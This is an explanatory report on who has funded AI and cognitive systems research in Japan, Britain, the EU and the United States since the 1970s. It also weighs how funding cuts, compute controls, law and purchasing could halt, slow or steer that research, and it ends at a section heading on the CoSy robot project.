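# Public and company funding of cognitive systems and AI research in Japan, Korea, the EU and the United States, and whether anyone could stop it

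## What cognitive systems research is, who pays for it, and what stopping it would mean

Cognitive systems research is the attempt to build machines that perceive, reason, learn and act in situations their designers did not list in advance. Research funders used the name mostly in the 2000s, but governments and companies in Japan, Korea, the European Union and the United States have paid for such work under different names since the early 1980s. The usual name today is artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers now want part of this work stopped. Whether anyone could stop it depends a good deal on who pays for it and how those funders start or end a line of research.

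### What funders meant by a cognitive system

The best-known American definition came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002), who ran the agency's computing office, wrote that they thought cheap processors had led engineers to build systems so large that hardly anyone could understand, maintain or defend them. They proposed a system that would look after itself. It should learn from experience and advice, explain what it was doing and why, and abandon unproductive lines of reasoning. After an anomaly, it should work out what went wrong and anticipate the next one. Non-experts should be able to run it. The first product they planned was an assistant that would work with one executive or battlefield commander for years and learn from their shared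 experience.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, used its Sixth Framework Programme (one of the EU's multi-year research budgets) to ask for physical systems that perceive, understand and interact with their surroundings, and that evolve towards human-like performance in tasks that require knowledge of the situation. The researchers behind CoSy, a robot project with seven founding partners in five countries, wrote in their 2004 summary that this goal was far beyond the state of the art and would remain so for many years. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, includes the same judgement. The Commission still funded the project, which offered intermediate targets instead. This is fairly normal, because an objective of this kind sets a direction and nobody expects a finished product at the end of the grant.

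By 2007 the Commission was putting more emphasis on gaps in a system's knowledge and on situations that nobody had specified in its design. Hans-Georg Stork, an official in its cognitive systems unit who was giving his personal views, said the word "cognitive" seemed fair because robots that work close to people keep encountering novelty, uncertainty and change. They therefore have to reason and learn about their surroundings as well as extract information from them.

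Other definitions were looser. The British government's Foresight programme, which brought brain scientists and computer scientists together, acknowledged in 2003 that no universally accepted definition existed. The working definition in Foresight's *Where brains meet technology* covers both natural and artificial information-processing systems, including the human brain, so it excludes very little as a guide to what to fund. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, still warned that the term may mean different things to different people. He treated the abilities to understand, learn and explain as central.

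DARPA and the Commission were both interested in how machines handle surprises. Suppose a household robot has to bring a cup from the kitchen. According to CORDIS, an early EU project on machine vision had fetching and delivering objects in a realistic home as one of its intended tasks. A scripted robot drives to the kitchen, finds the shelf, closes its gripper at the stored position and drives back. One morning the cup is behind a jug. If the programmer foresaw this, the script has a branch for it. Otherwise, the robot reports an error or delivers the jug, and it will do the same tomorrow.

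A learning robot on the same errand detects that the scene is not what it expected. It has no record of whether the jug will move, so it plans a way to find out, such as pushing the jug gently, looking from the side or asking the owner. Once it has the cup, it stores the episode as a type of problem with a known solution, so the next day it has less trouble with a box in front of the cereal. It can also explain why it moved the jug if the owner asks.

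European researchers set out to build each of these steps. The CoSy project planned robots that would classify a new phenomenon as a type of object, event, difficulty or solution, and would ask a tutor for help when stuck. One of its test scenarios, "The Philosopher", required a robot to explain what it had done and what would have happened if it had acted differently. A later project listed in CORDIS aimed to build a system that would model its own understanding, identify the gaps and plan how to fill them.

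The two robots differ partly in degree. The CoSy researchers warned that a machine starting from something close to a blank slate might face a search so large that it would take evolutionary timescales, so a learning robot also relies on much that its designers built in. Unlike the scripted robot, it changes its later behaviour in response to the surprise.

The label "cognitive systems" faded slowly in the 2010s. IBM executives took it up for commercial systems that would give advice as well as obey commands, while public funders and researchers went back to "artificial intelligence". In the 2020s a narrower term, "frontier model", came into use for any of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "Cognitive system" describes what a machine should be able to do, whereas "frontier model" describes its rank among other machines, so the models that qualify change whenever somebody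 releases a better one. A ban on frontier development would not affect most of what the Commission funded in the 2000s, while a ban on cognitive systems research, on the British definition, would cover speech recognition and some of neuroscience.

### Three kinds of payer

A programme here means a plan with a budget, a set period, stated goals and someone who selects the projects. Programmes differ more in who selects the projects than in their goals.

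Civil research agencies, such as the Commission or a national research council, publish calls for proposals that give a topic, the expected impact and often a suggested grant size. One later EU call for robotics and "other artificial cognitive systems", listed in CORDIS, suggested two to four million euros per project, but applicants could request other amounts. Teams write proposals, outside experts rank them (peer review), and the agency funds the best until the money runs out. Applicants decide a lot for themselves. Stork wrote that the Commission asked applicants to choose their own scenarios to guide and test the research, to demonstrate an advance on the state of the art, and to publish benchmarks whenever possible.

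Referees also influence which proposals get funded. Foresight saw a need for interdisciplinary proposals to compete on equal terms with conventional ones, and the programme later drew up a list of 60 referees who understood the work on both sides. An agency that wants to end a line of research usually leaves the topic out of its next call for proposals. Projects with signed grants normally run to their end dates, so the decision affects the field gradually.

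Defence agencies let one person decide much more of what gets funded. DARPA began its cognitive systems effort with a broad announcement that set out a vision and invited ideas. In the article that publicised it, Brachman and Lemnios also advertised for programme managers, who would define the programmes and secure the money for them. A programme manager typically sets milestones, tests the funded teams against them, and can drop a team or a whole approach that falls short. No panel of academic peers has to agree, so programmes can start and end quickly. The eventual customer also belongs to the same department, as the idea of a commander's assistant suggests.

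A company can fund research without a call for proposals or peer review. Its board approves an investment budget based on the returns it expects and what it thinks competitors will do, and its managers spend the money on staff, chips and data centres. Spending on chips and data centres counts as capital expenditure because they are lasting assets. The company also decides how much of the resulting research to publish. Competition can make a board reluctant to stop even when its members have doubts. Forster's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that the heads of the largest AI companies understand the dangers but are nonetheless in an "arms race". Russell was describing other people's motives, so his account is more a hypothesis about boards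 than evidence of how any particular board voted.

The three kinds of payer overlap, and charities sometimes join them, which makes it harder to trace a piece of research to a single source of money.

### Halting, slowing and steering

People who talk about "stopping AI" may mean halting, slowing or steering it. Halting means ending a kind of AI development everywhere for as long as the halt is meant to last. Slowing means making that development take longer, which companies also call "pacing". Steering means changing which methods, uses or safeguards people work on, but not necessarily the speed. Funders often steer research, as the Commission did when it asked for robots and DARPA did when it asked for assistants.

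A halt in the strict sense has serious advocates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a coordinated, collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI that might last decades, until there are robust technical solutions for keeping powerful systems from causing catastrophe. It distinguishes this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make such a shutdown possible. A government could build the Off Switch without ever ordering a moratorium. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) likewise describe the goal of a halt as stopping the advance of AI capabilities globally. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want governments to prepare for a halt before they need one.

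One plan from Barnett and colleagues is a "Chip Production Moratorium", under which the world would stop making new AI chips but developers could keep using the ones they already have. The researchers think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. Despite its name, the plan would slow AI development rather than stop it under the definitions above.

A ban would also have to define exactly what it forbids. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training a model, on running it once trained (inference) and on adjusting it further (post-training). These categories suit systems that are trained first and released afterwards. CoSy's researchers, however, wanted open-ended, lifelong learning and expressly ruled out methods that separate training from use. A robot that kept learning in someone's kitchen would have no single training run to prohibit.

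### The levers

An actor is a body that can make one decision and carry it out, such as a government, a company or a chip supplier. Actors can influence AI development mainly through money, compute, law and purchasing.

Funding is the simplest thing to stop. A funder can withdraw its money without agreement from the rest of the world, and doing so directly affects only the people it was paying.

Controls on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, can reach further. Barnett and colleagues regard compute as the main point of intervention because production of the relevant chips is concentrated in dozens of advanced factories. Those factories depend on specialised equipment such as EUV machines, which print fine circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that AI development needs and very few suppliers can provide, can withhold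 it, ration it or attach conditions to its use.

Only some of the technical means are ready, though. In a preliminary grading, the same researchers found no technological hurdles to tracking chip shipments or verifying that a factory has shut down, but chips that verify their own location or enforce rules on their own use still lack functional prototypes. Better algorithms could also make controls on compute less effective by letting developers do more with less, so the catalogue extends beyond chips to bans on some algorithmic research and tracking of key researchers.

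Law can forbid an activity, license it or require developers to disclose what they are doing. One common device is a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Unlike a grant condition, a law binds people who never took the government's money. But it generally has no force abroad, and somebody has to check compliance. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after deployment would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. A reader who thinks the danger is unlikely therefore has little reason to accept the intrusion in advance.

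Purchasing is the weakest way to stop research but a fairly good way to steer it. A government or large firm that buys AI systems can refuse a type of product, or require in the contract that the system be able to explain its decisions. But a seller with plenty of other customers can decline the business. States also have rougher means, including espionage and sabotage, but those work by coercion against someone else's programme.

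### Why ending one's own spending is different

When a funder withdraws its money, its programme ends, but the work continues if someone else takes it up. This is called substitution, whether the work is taken up by another funder or in another country.

Britain's Foresight project on cognitive systems launched its findings in November 2003 and had no research grants to hand out. A year later, Foresight (2004) reported that four research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, had invited proposals in response and had already received 15. Twenty-five investment companies had sent representatives to a briefing. This shows how easily a line of research can find new funders once a community of researchers exists, but it is poor evidence of what happens after a ban, because the handover was planned and nobody was trying to prevent it.

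In the same case, however, the Wellcome Trust offered its money on condition that others matched it. When funders depend on each other like this, one funder's withdrawal can remove more money than that funder contributed.

Cutting funding cannot undo what past spending has produced. CoSy planned to put its code, development tools and papers on an open website, and researchers take their skills with them to their next employer. Trained models make the problem harder. Barnett and colleagues argue that once a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. Even if another funder replaces all the money, it needs time to decide, hire and equip, so a withdrawal may slow work without stopping it. How much it slows depends on which funders remain and what they can buy.

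Most plans for halting the research assume that several parties would have to act together. Barnett and colleagues allow that a state might impose the chip moratorium alone as a last resort, though they suggest that in practice the possibility of acting alone may lead rivals to coordinate.

It is unclear who would decide to stop the research. Russell, in Forster's account, looks to world leaders acting collectively, but in 2025 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* found too little consensus or political will for a halt. The body with the power to stop research may also not be the one with the right to do so. A chip supplier might be able to withhold the chips every frontier developer needs, but no electorate has authorized it to make that decision. A parliament with a clear mandate to ban a kind of research has little control over laboratories abroad.

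## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western responses, 1973 to 1993

### The Lighthill report and the British cuts

The best-known early case of a funder turning against AI is British. By about 1970 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, writes that Brian Flowers, the council's head, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for a review to help it decide such requests. Howe (2007), who led Edinburgh's AI department for almost two decades, gives a less flattering reason in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. He recalls that the department's senior researchers had fallen out and that the council had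 heard about it.

Lighthill had no background in the subject. He spent about two months on his survey, or thirty-nine working days at £12.60 a day, according to the expenses Agar found in his papers (*What is science for?*, 2020). The council published the survey in early 1973, with comments from supporters and opponents, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill put the automation of practical tasks, such as reading printed characters, in category A, and computer models of the brain and nervous system in category C. Category B, "Building Robots", lay between them and covered machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that play games or stack imaginary blocks. He thought automation could continue as engineering and brain modelling as biology, so AI existed as a field only if work in category B contributed something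 valuable to both, and he doubted that it did.

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten possible moves at each step of a problem, there are a million possible six-step sequences and a billion nine-step ones, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. He found that programs did well when people had given them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. His example was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data.

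Researchers objected strongly. McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, complained that most people in the field would not recognise their own work in Lighthill's categories. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues at American institutions wrote to Flowers. Agar also shows that the council had guided Lighthill before he began, so his survey was less independent than it appeared. Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh group and Lighthill's angriest critic, had himself divided the field in nearly the same way in a report to the council some years earlier, with a question mark on the bridge category.

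Funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*. Neither he nor Howe gives a total for the cuts. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) gives the best indication of their size. By 1979 the university's AI department, once one of the few AI centres in the world, had four academic staff.

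The university also made some of these decisions. In 1974 one of its committees reviewed the feuding groups, kept AI research, merged most of it into a single department and gave Michie a separate unit. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by making that reorganisation possible. The department did do good work, but it had a staff of four, so his claim is hard to accept in full.

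Some of the researchers moved elsewhere, and some changed the name or subject of their work. The psychologist Richard Gregory had already left for Bristol in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, sided with Lighthill and moved to Sussex in 1974. He had coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply to the report and preferred it to "AI" for his own work. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who worked on the theory of computation, joined Edinburgh's computer scientists in 1979. Stephen Salter, who had helped to build the department's robot Freddy, later became famous for his work on wave power.

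The report also led the US Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI work, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's official study of American computing research. DARPA afterwards moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. Similar American pressure predated the report, though. Since 1969 a law known as the Mansfield Amendment had limited the military's basic research to work with a direct and apparent use.

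Those who stayed at Edinburgh worked a lot on automated reasoning. David Warren developed the department's version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Howe says it strongly influenced the next large AI programme, funded by the Japanese government.

### How the Fifth Generation machines were meant to reason

Japan announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981 (Warren, 1982, *A view of the fifth generation and its impact*). The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had spent 1979 to 1981 on preliminary studies and began the project work in 1982. Earlier computer generations had differed mainly in their components, but the Japanese planners wanted a machine for the 1990s that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, so that users could describe what they wanted instead of programming every step.

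They chose logic programming as the way to do it. A conventional program is a list of instructions, whereas a logic program is a list of statements that the machine takes to be true. Here is a very small one, in the notation of Prolog:

```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(kenji, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Hana is a parent of Kenji, and Kenji is a parent of Yumi. The third is a rule that makes X a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks who Hana's grandchildren are, which in Prolog is the goal `grandparent(hana, W)`.

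1. The machine matches the goal with the rule. X becomes Hana, Z becomes the unknown W, and two smaller goals replace the original one: `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, W)`.
2. It matches the first of these with the first fact, so Y becomes Kenji.
3. The second goal has now become `parent(kenji, W)`. It matches the second fact, and W becomes Yumi.

The answer took three logical inferences, each a successful match. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. At 100 million LIPS, a computer could answer this question about 33 million times a second.

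The planners expected logic programs to run well in parallel, on many processors at once. If Hana had five children, five processors could each follow one child. The program does not specify which child to try first, so a programmer would not have to divide up the work by hand. But some steps have to wait for others. The machine cannot usefully start searching for Kenji's children until it has found that Y is Kenji.

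The project's own language, KL1, treated each goal as a small process that paused until another process supplied the data it needed. The project had originally planned to run Prolog itself in parallel, and Wikipedia's *Fifth Generation Computer* attributes the change to the work of Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist. Unlike Prolog, which goes back and tries another rule when its first choice fails, a KL1 process commits to the rule it has selected, so programmers who wanted to search through alternatives had to write the search themselves.

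The engineers first built sequential inference machines, which worked through inferences one at a time and served as the researchers' workstations. They then developed five designs for parallel inference machines. Each design used a network to connect clusters of processors that could carry out different instructions at the same time, and ran an operating system called PIMOS. Applications included a program for legal reasoning.

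Wikipedia gives the project's speed target as 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), when ordinary workstations managed about 100,000. The Swedish logician Sten-Åke Tärnlund reviewed the results at the end of the project in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992). He put the parallel machines at about 100 million LIPS, the bottom of that range, and judged that the project had more than met its target. He admitted that these might not be quite equivalent to the original LIPS, probably because a step in KL1 is not the same amount of work as a step in Prolog.

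By Lighthill's reasoning, even this thousandfold gain would have helped little. In the example of the ten moves, the same gain allowed only three more steps of blind search. To reason well, the machines also needed people to give them good knowledge and good ways to avoid pointless branches.

### Who paid for the project and who controlled it

In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million by his conversion) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is more than $400,000 per engineer per year, so most of the money must have gone to things other than salaries, such as building the machines.

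The ministry coordinated the programme and set its direction. The work centred on a new institute, ICOT, in which Japanese computer companies had a share. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, worked with engineers on loan from industry. JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese body that promoted computing, records that it too sent many engineers to the institute.

This arrangement differed from both DARPA's and the European Commission's. The ministry was able to keep one technical plan going for ten years. The companies learned about the institute's work through their own staff, but they could ignore it when they designed their products, and nobody in the programme could make them adopt logic programming.

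### What the announcement set off abroad

The planners had set out to overtake the American computer industry. In June 1992 the *New York Times* looked back on the fear the project had caused and named two American responses, a research consortium of private companies and a large Defense Department programme. Watkins reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

The consortium was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. Its members, normally competitors, funded it jointly to share the cost of long-term research. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use, which continued in a separate company in the 1990s. MCC is the easiest of the responses to attribute to Japan. The newspaper says plainly that the companies formed it in response to the Fifth Generation, and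 it is difficult to see what else would have brought these rivals together then.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983, was much bigger, with $1 billion committed over a planned ten years. DARPA wanted faster parallel computers and machines that could see, understand speech and give expert advice. It chose three military applications to prove the technology: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), citing Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, explains that expert systems were to supply the reasoning in all three. An expert system applies if-then rules collected from human specialists, much as the rule about grandparents applied to Hana. American researchers mostly wrote theirs in another language, LISP, but the two governments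 were funding similar ideas.

About 60 per cent of the programme's funds went to industry. The National Research Council gives totals for federal spending on AI with and without Strategic Computing. The middle row below is the difference between them, an estimate of the programme's yearly share.

| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
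| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Over these five years, Strategic Computing spent about $435 million on AI. The Japanese project, which the United States feared, cost slightly less over ten years. Other US spending on AI nearly tripled in the same five years.

The *New York Times* says fear of Japan caused the new DARPA programme "in part", which seems about right. DARPA had been the main American funder of AI since the 1960s, and the National Research Council traces the programme to a domestic shift towards research with military uses. The programme's self-driving Army vehicle was not an obvious response to a Japanese computer. But its technical goals overlapped with the Japanese ones, and DARPA announced it less than two years after Japan announced its own project. Japan probably affected the programme's size and timing more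 than its direction.

Britain launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report. It paid companies and universities to work together on advanced computing and had about £350 million over five years, some £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. Williams and colleagues call it the British response to the Fifth Generation. Howe attributes the change of mood to the growing number of expert systems that did useful work. Both probably mattered, since British researchers could cite these successes to ministers who had a reason to listen because of the Japanese project. A review meeting in September 1982 produced the plan that became the AI part of Alvey. The next month, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, although Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

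Edinburgh's AI department had lost most of a decade to lack of funding, but it recovered quickly once money returned. Its academic staff rose from four to fifteen. Alvey money paid for a five-year project on continuous speech and for a design assistant for mechanical engineers, which researchers later adapted to drug design. The department also set up an institute to sell its skills to industry, which after ten years had a turnover of just under £1 million and large clients in Japan and the United States.

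The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began its first main phase in 1984 with about 1.5 billion ecus (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), half from the Community and half from the participants. It covered microelectronics, software, office systems and factory automation as well as knowledge processing, and it required firms and laboratories in different countries to work together. Fear of Japan explains less about ESPRIT, because European manufacturers were losing customers to American companies, above all IBM, and would have wanted help even without the Fifth Generation project. ESPRIT's most durable result was arguably the cross-border consortium, which the Commission went on using for projects like CoSy.

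Smaller countries reacted too. Tärnlund counts the creation of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science among the project's effects. In their preface to the evaluations, Uchida and Fuchi (1992) also list the project's influence on government programmes in many countries, though they ran the project and so had an interest in believing this.

### The two verdicts on the Japanese project

When the project closed, the *New York Times* called it a failure that had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi told the newspaper, adding that critics now complained that he had not achieved his grand goals.

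The commercial judgement is fair, and Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher on automated reasoning, gave the technical reason in his June 1992 *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. He argued that special hardware ought to help with logic, but designers needed years to build it, and by then general-purpose computers had improved enough to make up the difference. The ministry made this worse by patiently keeping to a choice that had looked sensible in 1982 while the industry moved elsewhere.

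Keith Clark of Imperial College London was friendly to the project but had doubts. In Clark (1992), *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, he expected the software to be the project's lasting legacy, asked whether it had needed to build five parallel machines, and wanted a comparison with ordinary hardware. He believed the project's claims about KL1 but warned that they remained unproven to people outside Japan, some of whom were looking for an excuse to call the project a failure.

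Scientists judged the project much more favourably. Tärnlund ranked the institute's work with the best in the world. Such praise is somewhat less reliable because the organisers had invited overseas researchers who had worked with the project to evaluate it. The claim that the project trained people is stronger, since its critics also accepted that claim. The *New York Times* wrote that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. That is compatible with Ishikawa's figure of around 100 if engineers came and went and the newspaper also counted people outside the institute. Bibel thought the exchanges with foreign researchers were extremely important for a country that had found it hard to open up to the international research community.

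How the engineers used this training is harder to establish. In American patent records to 1997, Hitachi had 192 patents related to AI, second only to IBM, and Mitsubishi, Toshiba and NEC also ranked high. But the category is broad and these large electronics firms patent a great deal, so a link to the Fifth Generation is only a possibility.

The project's research phase ended in March 1993, and JIPDEC announced two further years of work to spread the results. During that time programmers moved KL1 to ordinary Unix computers, according to KubeDojo's online teaching text *The Japanese Threat*, which dates the institute's closure to March 1995. The language therefore outlasted the special machines it was designed for. By then MITI had started another computer research programme, Real World Computing.

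### What happened when the money stopped

The lean periods after 1973 and in the late 1980s are known in the field as "AI winters". They are the best historical evidence of what happens when funding is withdrawn, but they had different causes. In the first, a British funder lost confidence and cut its support. In the second, US federal spending on AI was still growing in 1988, and much of the trouble started in the market.

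The clearest example of a technology that died out is the LISP machine, an expensive computer built to run LISP. Several new firms started making them because of Strategic Computing and the fashion for expert systems. Engineering workstations from Sun Microsystems and others then became good enough to run LISP. The LISP machine industry collapsed for much the same reason that the Japanese machines found no buyers, although neither country had copied the other's hardware. To keep this line of work going, a government would have had to outspend the whole general-purpose computer industry.

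Strategic Computing's contractors also struggled to meet the milestones of its main military projects, partly because the AI did not work well enough and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. Interest in high-performance computing shifted to problems such as weather prediction. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. The agency still funded AI within programmes with more practical names, and in 2002 it openly resumed funding research on machines that learn and reason.

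Expert systems also survived, somewhat reduced. Users had found them brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make the rules useless. Some began to call them "knowledge-based systems", a more modest term. By one estimate, more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use by 1997. By then software companies were also building expert systems into larger products, where few customers would have thought of them as AI.

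Speech recognition is the clearest example of substitution. Lighthill wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech were "wholly wasted". DARPA had started a five-year programme on the same problem in 1971, at $3 million a year. HARPY, one of the systems it funded, came close to the programme's goals or may have exceeded them, but the agency had not settled in advance how to test the results. After an argument about whether the programme had succeeded, DARPA ended it in 1976 and dropped the planned second phase.

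James and Janet Baker had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the programme's main contractors. They ignored most of what linguists know about English and relied on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another. In 1975 they joined IBM, which kept funding speech research after DARPA stopped. They grew impatient with IBM and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech less than three years later. With few alternatives left, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 under Strategic Computing, this time with agreed tests, and gave Dragon a contract in 1986. Dragon released a program for continuous dictation in 1997.

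No single loss of funding ended this work, because each time the Bakers found another funder or paid for it themselves. But they nearly ran out of options around 1982, and the National Research Council notes that government contracts helped keep Dragon in business in its early years. Companies do not always replace lost funding. IBM had a commercial use for speech recognition in the 1970s, but nobody offered to replace the British grants for robots that stacked toy blocks.

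Another difficulty in using these episodes to predict the effect of a ban is that funders cut AI when it looked disappointing, and other funders could see the same results. If a government stopped research that was going well, others would have a much stronger reason to take it up. On the other hand, a small team in the 1970s needed only a few salaries and access to a shared computer to continue, so a replacement funder did not need to be rich.

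Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, had at most a small part in the large plans of the early 1980s, but research on them survived without that support. Lighthill had classed them as part of the study of the brain, which he was willing to support, and Longuet-Higgins's group at Edinburgh had published an early network that learned to associate patterns in 1969. Longuet-Higgins also supervised Geoffrey Hinton's doctoral thesis on how a vision system can find the most consistent interpretation of many uncertain parts. Hinton completed it at Edinburgh in 1977, during the British AI winter, and later worked in the United States. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it, so a network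 can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. That year, the Japanese project and Strategic Computing were both still spending most of their effort on systems that reasoned from rules written by people.

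## The European Union's cognitive systems programme, 2001 to 2013

### From cognitive vision to robots

The European programme started with computer vision. Around 2001, under its Fifth Framework Programme (FP5), the Commission funded a small batch of projects in "cognitive vision", and in March 2002 it launched a network, ECVision, to connect the people working on them. Král, who headed the Commission's robotics unit in 2013, describes cognitive vision as an attempt to make vision systems more robust by enabling them to learn, weigh alternative solutions and develop new ways of interpreting what they see.

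One of these projects, Cognitive Vision Systems, had to deliver methods for recognising objects and events in large scenes and for acquiring basic skills, and then combine them in prototypes, according to CORDIS. CORDIS's *Cognitive Vision Systems* also reports that the project's leader believed robots able to do domestic chores might be just a decade away. Around 2008 Gusz Eiben, an AI professor in Amsterdam who also had EU funding, still thought robots in the home were five to ten years off, according to *European robots getting smarter, safer, and more sensitive*, a brochure from the Commission's news service, ICT Results.

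According to CORDIS, ECVision's members had to write a research roadmap, a model curriculum and a textbook, and build contacts with industry. The Commission was therefore paying to create a research community as well as to produce research, and it did the same in the next two Framework Programmes.

In FP6 the Commission widened the subject from vision to whole systems that perceive, reason and act. Leslie Smith recalls in a University of Stirling guide to related initiatives that the Commission first set aside about €25 million. It received more than 70 proposals by October 2003, the winning projects began work in September 2004, and a much larger sum followed the year after. FP6 eventually funded more than 40 projects in the area. The first two FP7 calls, in 2007 and 2008, offered €96 million and €97 million. ICT Results describes this as double the FP6 level, which implies that FP6 provided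 about €100 million.

Commission officials gave two very different totals for FP7. In a March 2012 talk, *EU-funded research in Cognitive Systems and Robotics* (2012), one official counted more than 100 projects and nearly €400 million in funding since 2007. The published budgets fit this total well. The 2007 and 2008 calls, plus €73 million for Call 7 in the 2011–12 plan, add up to €266 million, which leaves a plausible €130 million or so for the two years in between.

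In 2013, however, Král wrote that FP7 had invested some €700 million in over 100 projects. After the 2012 talk, the Commission still had to award Call 9, worth €82 million, and Call 10. For his figure to be right, Call 10 would have needed more than €200 million, over twice the size of either early call. Perhaps he included the participants' own contributions or robotics projects from other parts of FP7. *ICT As Priority Area in FP7*, from WBC-RTI, a research portal for the Western Balkans, gives €9.11 billion as the total for FP7's computing and communications research, so even €700 million would be under 8 per cent of it.

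### How the Commission set the direction

Several bodies took part in the decision to fund this research. In December 2006 the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted FP7, and the Council adopted the more specific programme that covered computing. European Commission officials then wrote a work programme, which turned the broad themes into topics with budgets. For the *ICT* work programme of 2007–08, they took advice from an expert group, workshops and "technology platforms", in which companies and academics agree on what research they want. A Programme Committee of national representatives also contributed and had to agree to the text.

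The 80 members of the robotics platform EUROP published a research agenda in 2006. They examined 120 challenges for European robotics and found that 41 per cent needed more research on advanced behaviours such as reasoning and cooperation. The Commission then wrote in the work programme that its cognitive systems research would address problems from EUROP's agenda. Through EUROP, companies and laboratories had a good deal of influence over the topic before anyone had submitted a proposal.

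The Commission issued a broad call for systems that could "achieve general goals in a largely unsupervised way" and adapt without outside reprogramming, or that could cooperate with people because they understood their surroundings and their own abilities. Applicants had to choose one of three areas: robots that handle objects, systems that monitor and control processes such as manufacturing, or interfaces that understand people's speech, gestures and emotions. They could use statistics, stored knowledge, ideas from biology or a mixture.

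In his talk *Towards a Scientific Foundation for Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2012), Stork called the programme "agnostic" about scientific paradigms and cited the saying that a cat's colour does not matter as long as it catches mice. The Commission thus avoided the risk that the Japanese ministry had taken with logic programming, because the failure of one method could not bring down the programme. But it also spread its money over approaches that were hard to compare.

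Outside experts gave each proposal three scores from 0 to 5, for its scientific quality, its team and management, and its likely impact. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total.

CDTI, a Spanish innovation agency, counted 187 proposals for the first call, and the Commission funded 27, or about one in seven. If it spent the call's whole €96 million budget, the average grant was around €3.6 million. Competition was much stiffer than in some neighbouring fields, such as future communication networks, where researchers submitted 171 proposals for €200 million.

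The winners had to build demonstrators that worked largely on their own in demanding, open-ended environments. The Commission reimbursed up to 75 per cent of research costs for universities and small firms but normally only 50 per cent for large companies, which therefore had to want the results enough to pay the rest themselves.

The Commission could reject a proposal at any time if it contravened fundamental ethical principles. This power applied to one project at a time. The call set no limit on how capable or autonomous a system might become, and applicants gained by promising more autonomy.

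Unlike a DARPA programme manager, nobody in this chain could redirect the research alone. Officials would have needed the committee's agreement even to leave cognitive systems out of the next work programme. This arrangement also made the programme fairly stable for researchers, who could expect another call every year or two.

### CoSy, from plan to working robots

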